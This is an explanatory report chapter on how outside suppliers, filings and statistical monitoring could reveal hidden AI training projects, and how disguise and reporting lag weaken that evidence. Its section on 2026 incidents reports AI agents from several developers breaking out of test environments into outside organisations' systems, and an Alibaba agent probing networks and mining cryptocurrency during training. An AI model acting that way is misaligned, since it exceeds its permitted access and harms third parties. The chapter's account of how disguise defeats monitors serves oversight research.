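A developer that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres has fewer outside companies that could notice a hidden project. Google is the clearest case among the leading developers, because it trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, mostly in its own buildings. Amazon has also designed its own AI chips, but it trained its Nova Pro model on both these and Nvidia's. In China, Alibaba has its own cloud and reportedly trains on both its own chips and Nvidia's.

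| Developer | Main source of chips | Main source of data centres | Outside companies that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own designs | Its own | Broadcom, TSMC, memory makers, utilities, builders |
| Amazon | Its own designs and Nvidia | Its own | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers, utilities, builders |
| Meta and SpaceX | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly their own | Nvidia, server makers, utilities, builders |
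| OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly rented | Mostly rented | Cloud providers and their lenders, landlords and chip suppliers |

The companies in Google's row know a lot about its total capacity. Broadcom knows how many chips it has delivered, and a utility knows how much power a site draws. Neither would normally know if Google moved 2 per cent of its chips from one job to another. Anthropic, by contrast, has large agreements with SpaceX and Nscale and a 20-year lease with TeraWulf, and each of these suppliers has its own lenders and reporting duties.

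Suppose, with invented numbers, that each outside supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a hidden project. With six suppliers, the chance that at least one reveals it is

1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.47.

With two suppliers, the probability that at least one raises an alarm if a project exists is only 0.19. If there were no false alarms, silence from both would lower the probability of a project from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, while silence from all six would lower it to about 0.5 per cent.

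Few developers rely entirely on their own computing capacity. Google rents chips from SpaceX, and Meta has a contract with CoreWeave worth about four times CoreWeave's annual revenue. But a company with plenty of its own capacity can choose which work to send to outside providers, and it would presumably keep a secret project in-house.

### Hidden projects that look ordinary

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that if one source of evidence is just a randomly scrambled version of another, nobody can do better on average with the scrambled one, whatever decision they have to make. Economists call this scrambling garbling.

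Opacity can have the same effect. In the power-line example, the detection rate was 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate 5 per cent. Now suppose that a share *q* of hidden projects look exactly like ordinary customers. Those projects produce a trace only as often as innocent customers do, or 5 per cent of the time. The overall detection rate is then

(1 − *q*) × 80% + *q* × 5%.

If half of hidden projects look ordinary, the detection rate is 42.5% (half of 80% plus half of 5%). The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 8.5, so a trace raises the probability of a project from 1% to about 8%, instead of 14%. Replacing a random half of the observer's reports with made-up ones that showed a trace 5% of the time would have the same effect.

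| Share of hidden projects that look ordinary | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a trace | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 16 | 14% | 0.2% |
| Half | 42.5% | 8.5 | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Three-quarters | 23.75% | 4.75 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Nine in ten | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| All | 5% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

With the costs assumed earlier, an inspection is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden project exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. A single trace is no longer enough to justify an inspection once about 74 per cent of hidden projects look ordinary.

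*q* is very hard to measure. An estimate of the detection rate based on projects that eventually came to light leaves out those disguised well enough never to be found, so the true rate may be much lower. Developers also choose how much to spend on disguise, and those with the most to hide have reason to spend the most.

### Legitimate secrecy and confidential reports

Companies have legitimate reasons for much of this secrecy beyond hiding their training plans from competitors. A supplier that reveals one customer's price may have to offer it to others. Publishing the exact location of valuable chips could help thieves or saboteurs. A hospital that rents a cluster to analyse patients' records has a duty to keep those records private.

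Companies may exaggerate the commercial harm from disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (2022) describes how many firms fought a 1997 proposal to make them publish more detail about the parts of their business, arguing that it would help competitors. The article finds little evidence that reporting rules cause such harm, and questions whether this concern is the real reason for the lobbying. Akamah's finding about unprofitable customers supports that doubt. Still, an annual report mostly describes past business, and news of a training run in progress could be worth much more to a competitor.

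Confidential reporting to a regulator could meet many of these concerns while exposing hidden projects. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the customers involved. An AI supplier could similarly report who ultimately controls a large customer, how many chips it uses and how much capacity it has reserved for future years. The public would see only an anonymous customer, but the regulator could compare the supplier's report with the developer's own.

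If these reports let the regulator in the mixing example recognise all the projects that look ordinary to outsiders, its detection rate would return to the original 80 per cent, while the public's would stay at 42.5 per cent. The regulator could also publish totals, such as the number of very large training runs and how many of them developers had reported, without naming anyone.

This arrangement requires trust in the regulator, whose records would attract spies. Foreign governments would learn nothing unless the regulator shared the reports with them, and they might not believe what it told them. If the regulator's own government wanted to keep the project secret, confidential reports could help to hide it.

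Even in confidential reports, suppliers can't disclose facts they don't have. Confidential reporting would therefore help most with shell companies and unnamed customers, and much less with encrypted work. For a company like Google, the regulator would need a report from the developer itself. The regulator could check that report against Broadcom's deliveries and the utilities' records, but these would confirm only the total capacity.

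## How reporting lag weakens the evidence

Even a trace that identifies the customer and its type of work can arrive too late to be useful. Reporting lag is the time between an event and when an observer can learn of it. It consists of the time it takes for the event to leave a trace and for people to notice the trace, publish it, and connect it to the right developer.

Suppose a developer begins a hidden training run on 1 July, using chips it rents from a listed cloud company. Evidence of the run builds up as the bill grows, and the company's accountants notice a large new customer when they close the books at the end of September. On 9 November the company publishes its quarterly report, which doesn't name the customer, and a journalist works out the name a few weeks later. A 90-day run would have ended on 29 September, about six weeks before outsiders had any reason to look for it.

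Any of the four parts can take the longest. ByteDance's contract with Nscale took 15 months to appear in a public filing, but the *Financial Times* named ByteDance only five days later.

### The reporting calendar

The table shows the usual delays for the main public sources. The last column gives the worst-case wait, which occurs when an event happens just after a reporting period begins.

| Source | When it appears | Longest usual wait |
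|---|---|---|
| US current report | Within four business days of certain events | About a week |
| US quarterly report | 40 days after the quarter for larger companies, 45 for smaller ones | 132 to 137 days |
| US annual report | 60 days after the year for the largest companies, up to 90 for the smallest | 152 days for a fourth-quarter event at one of the largest companies, 425 for a figure it gives only once a year |
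| Large investors' holdings reports | 45 days after the quarter | 137 days |
| US customs statistics | About five weeks after the month | About 66 days |
| Satellite images | About a day after each pass, with a pass every one to five days | About a week, or longer under cloud |

The longest delay, 132 days, is a 92-day quarter plus the 40 days allowed for the report. If companies reported at the deadline, the report covering an event at a random point in the quarter would arrive 86 days after the event on average, but many large companies announce their results earlier. Suppliers' financial years also end in different months, so an observer who follows several suppliers gets some news every few weeks.

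Companies file current reports quickly, but they rarely have to file one about a customer. The rule covers important contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and renting out chips is ordinary business for a cloud company. The company must still report a rental contract if it substantially depends on that contract. Holdings reports show only the shares that large investors owned at the end of a quarter, so a fund that learned something about a supplier could buy and sell the supplier's shares within the quarter without either trade appearing.

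Official customs statistics give totals by product and country but do not name the buyer. Taiwan requires faster revenue reporting than the United States. Its listed companies, including TSMC, must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, although TSMC's figure covers every kind of chip it makes.

Satellite images show construction quickly, and construction may begin a year or more before any training, so the images can give early warning. Some loans and power-line applications can too. But when a developer starts a secret run in an existing building, nothing changes outside, so even daily images would not help.

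US quarterly reporting had not changed by late November 2026, but may soon. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) reports that on 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's review dated 23 November, still describes this as a proposal and expects final rules from the SEC's wider agenda in early 2027. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), dated 24 November, argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

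Half-yearly reports would have the same 40- or 45-day deadline as quarterly ones, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). An event on 1 January could then stay out of the accounts for 221 days (181 days for the half-year, plus 40). An event on 1 July would have to wait for the annual report, which could come 244 days later even at the largest companies. Each company would choose between quarterly and half-yearly reporting once a year and could not switch mid-year. Nasdaq's own rules currently require quarterly figures, so stock exchanges would also have to change their rules before companies could stop publishing them.

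### Who noticed first in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long each part of the delay takes. In each, a developer's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into an outside organisation's computer systems during internal tests or research, without the developer intending it. Some of the models were unreleased, so the organisations they reached had encountered undisclosed AI development by accident.

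| Case | Event | First to notice | When the developer knew | When the public learned the developer's role | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 12 August | Late September | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 24 July | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
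| Google's three cases | May | The testing firm Irregular told Google in late July | Late July | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was the quickest to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but did not identify the model. The next day, OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

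According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved and contacted Hugging Face again. Neither company had the full records, so they traced the activity to OpenAI by matching details between their two sets. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

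OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. An alert on 27 June led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were behaving unexpectedly, but they advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and resumed testing two days later. The company had a relevant alert 23 days before it understood what was happening. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

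The Medicare case was much slower. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates, which come from documents a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

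Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the US date. Up to 55 of them passed before OpenAI noticed, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The email went to a public inbox that agency staff checked once a day, so they didn't read it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, the prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and the prime minister told the public later that month.

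The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

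Almost all of the delay in Anthropic's disclosure came before it noticed the incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, but nobody looked for them until OpenAI's announcement prompted a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three cases by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

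Google waited longer to publish. The intrusions happened in May, in tests run by Irregular, an outside firm that also ran the tests in Anthropic's cases. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular, a supplier, privately told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said it had not announced them because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

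Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few leading developers with no disclosed lapse of this kind. By August, Google already knew about its lapse but had not disclosed it, so an observer who took its silence as a good sign would have been wrong.

It is publicly known whether four of the outside organisations noticed the incidents themselves. Hugging Face did, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. Four is a very small sample, and Hugging Face had suffered by far the largest attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Cases that nobody has found cannot be counted, so the true share that organisations notice may well be lower than one in four.

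Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission led to the reviews that uncovered the Medicare and Anthropic cases. Those cases might have stayed hidden for much longer if one outsider, Hugging Face, had not been alert. A secret training run would usually be harder to notice than any of these incidents because it would not disturb anyone else's computers.

In an earlier case, a cloud provider was the first to notice suspicious activity by an AI agent. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that Alibaba's own cloud service issued security alerts while researchers were training the agent. The alerts indicated attempts to reach other parts of the network and apparent cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting. When the alerts recurred, the researchers compared the alert times with their training logs and found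 that the agent was responsible.

That sequence resembles the Hugging Face case. The cloud service could detect a problem, but only the developer's logs showed the cause. Here, though, the provider and the developer belonged to the same company and could compare records immediately. The public found out only because the researchers chose to describe the episode in a paper.

### How long a careful observer has to wait

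An observer who watches a supplier over time may add a further delay by waiting for a second or third trace, because a single trace may be a false alarm. If the project is real, it continues during the wait. Kwon described much the same choice when he explained why OpenAI had not contacted Australia sooner.

Statisticians call this problem quickest-change detection. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factories to detect when a machine had begun to produce faulty goods. The inspector keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a fault and falls with evidence against one. The score never goes below zero, so a long good record can't offset evidence of a recent change. When the score passes a chosen limit, the inspector raises the alarm.

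In the power-line example, suppose the observer checks once a quarter for a trace, with the same detection rate of 80 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The points are the natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so a trace adds ln 16, or about 2.8 points, and a quarter without a trace subtracts about 1.6. With a limit of 3.7, two traces raise the alarm if they appear in consecutive quarters or with one quarter between them. After one trace and two quarters without a trace, the score is back at zero.

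In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such method can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible expected delay is roughly

ln(tolerated time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

and Page's method achieves it. The delay here is an average for the least favourable starting conditions. The information per observation is the average number of points that the score gains each quarter once a project exists:

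0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56 = 1.91.

If the observer tolerates one false alarm in ten years (40 quarters), the expected delay is ln 40 ÷ 1.91, or about two quarters.

The delay of two quarters is a rough approximation because there are so few observations. An exact calculation for the rule with a limit of 3.7 gives an average delay of 2.6 quarters and a false alarm about once in 56 years. An observer who raised the alarm at the first trace would wait 1.25 quarters on average but would have a false alarm every five years. The approximation falls between these two delays.

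The expected delay is much longer when projects are disguised. In the earlier example, the detection rate fell to 42.5 per cent when half the hidden projects looked ordinary. At that rate, the information per quarter falls from 1.91 to 0.62 and the expected delay rises to about six quarters.

That figure assumes that the disguise works about half the time for every project. If instead the same half of the projects look ordinary in every quarter, the observer will find the others in two or three quarters. The observer will probably never find the disguised ones unless a false alarm happens to point to one, so an average delay is of little use in describing them.

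Because the formula uses a logarithm, being more cautious about one site adds little delay. An observer who wants one false alarm every 20 years instead of every ten waits only about a month longer. Watching many sites adds more delay. With 1,000 sites, one false alarm per site every ten years would mean 100 false alarms a year. To get just one every ten years across all the sites, the observer can allow each site only one every 10,000 years, or 40,000 quarters. The expected delay is then about five and a half quarters, or 17 quarters with the disguise.

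More frequent evidence would help the most. If the observer had an equally informative trace every month, the expected delay at a single site would fall from about six months to two and a half, although a month's records would probably contain less information than a quarter's. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. A power-line upgrade that takes a year could produce a trace in four successive quarters at a site with no undisclosed AI development, and an observer who counted each as independent evidence would raise far too many false alarms.

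Publication adds further delay. If each quarter's traces appear 40 days after the quarter ends, a wait of two quarters becomes about seven months, and a wait of six quarters becomes more than 19 months.

### What happens during the delay

These delays matter because AI development moves quickly. As described earlier, chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and training methods improve threefold a year. A developer that kept pace with both would increase its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) 7.5-fold a year, doubling it about every four months.

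The next table shows how much a capability that doubles every four months would grow before an observer found out.

| Source of the delay | Days | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Current report, filed within a week | 7 | 4 per cent |
| Quarterly report, event at the start of the quarter | 132 | 2.1-fold |
| Proposed half-yearly report, event on 1 January | 221 | 3.5-fold |
| Two quarters of traces, then publication | About 222 | 3.5-fold |
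| Six quarters of traces, then publication | About 588 | 28-fold |

Doubling effective compute does not simply double a model's capability, and a hidden project's effective compute may grow more slowly than the industry's. A project that could not buy more chips would gain only from better methods, which would multiply its effective compute by about 1.5 in 132 days. The last row also assumes that the industry's pace continues for more than a year and a half, so its exact figure is unreliable.

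In the worst case, the two- to three-month training runs described earlier would all finish before the quarterly report appeared.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets explicit goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material. These goals roughly follow its estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor could become weapon parts within days or weeks, so the goal is one month. The goal is three months for the same materials in spent fuel, which a state would first have to process, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium, which need further enrichment.

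A regulator of AI could similarly start from how quickly the available chips could train a model. The site with 10,000 H100-equivalents described earlier would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 33 days, so the regulator would need a detection goal of about a month. With 2,500 H100-equivalents, the same run would take 132 days. Quarterly reports could be relied on to arrive before the run finished only if the site were smaller than that, and a customer that small would rarely appear in a big supplier's report.

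The comparison is inexact because the IAEA's goals concern known quantities of declared material, which inspectors can count on a schedule. A regulator would first need a similar inventory of chips. A secret run may also use chips that were running ordinary services the day before, so there may be no physical diversion to detect.

Evidence has to arrive within weeks to help stop a training run, but later evidence is still useful. A developer may use a model internally for months after training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and a regulator who learns of the model during that time can still demand safeguards or restrict its use. Evidence that arrives years later can support a penalty, and a developer that expects to be exposed eventually may decide not to hide its work, unless a few months' lead is worth more to it than any fine.

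Reporting deadlines would remove part of the delay. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament they would welcome it. California's SB 53 already gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If such a rule had covered the Medicare incident, Services Australia could have heard by late August instead of 10 September, but OpenAI would not have noticed any sooner.
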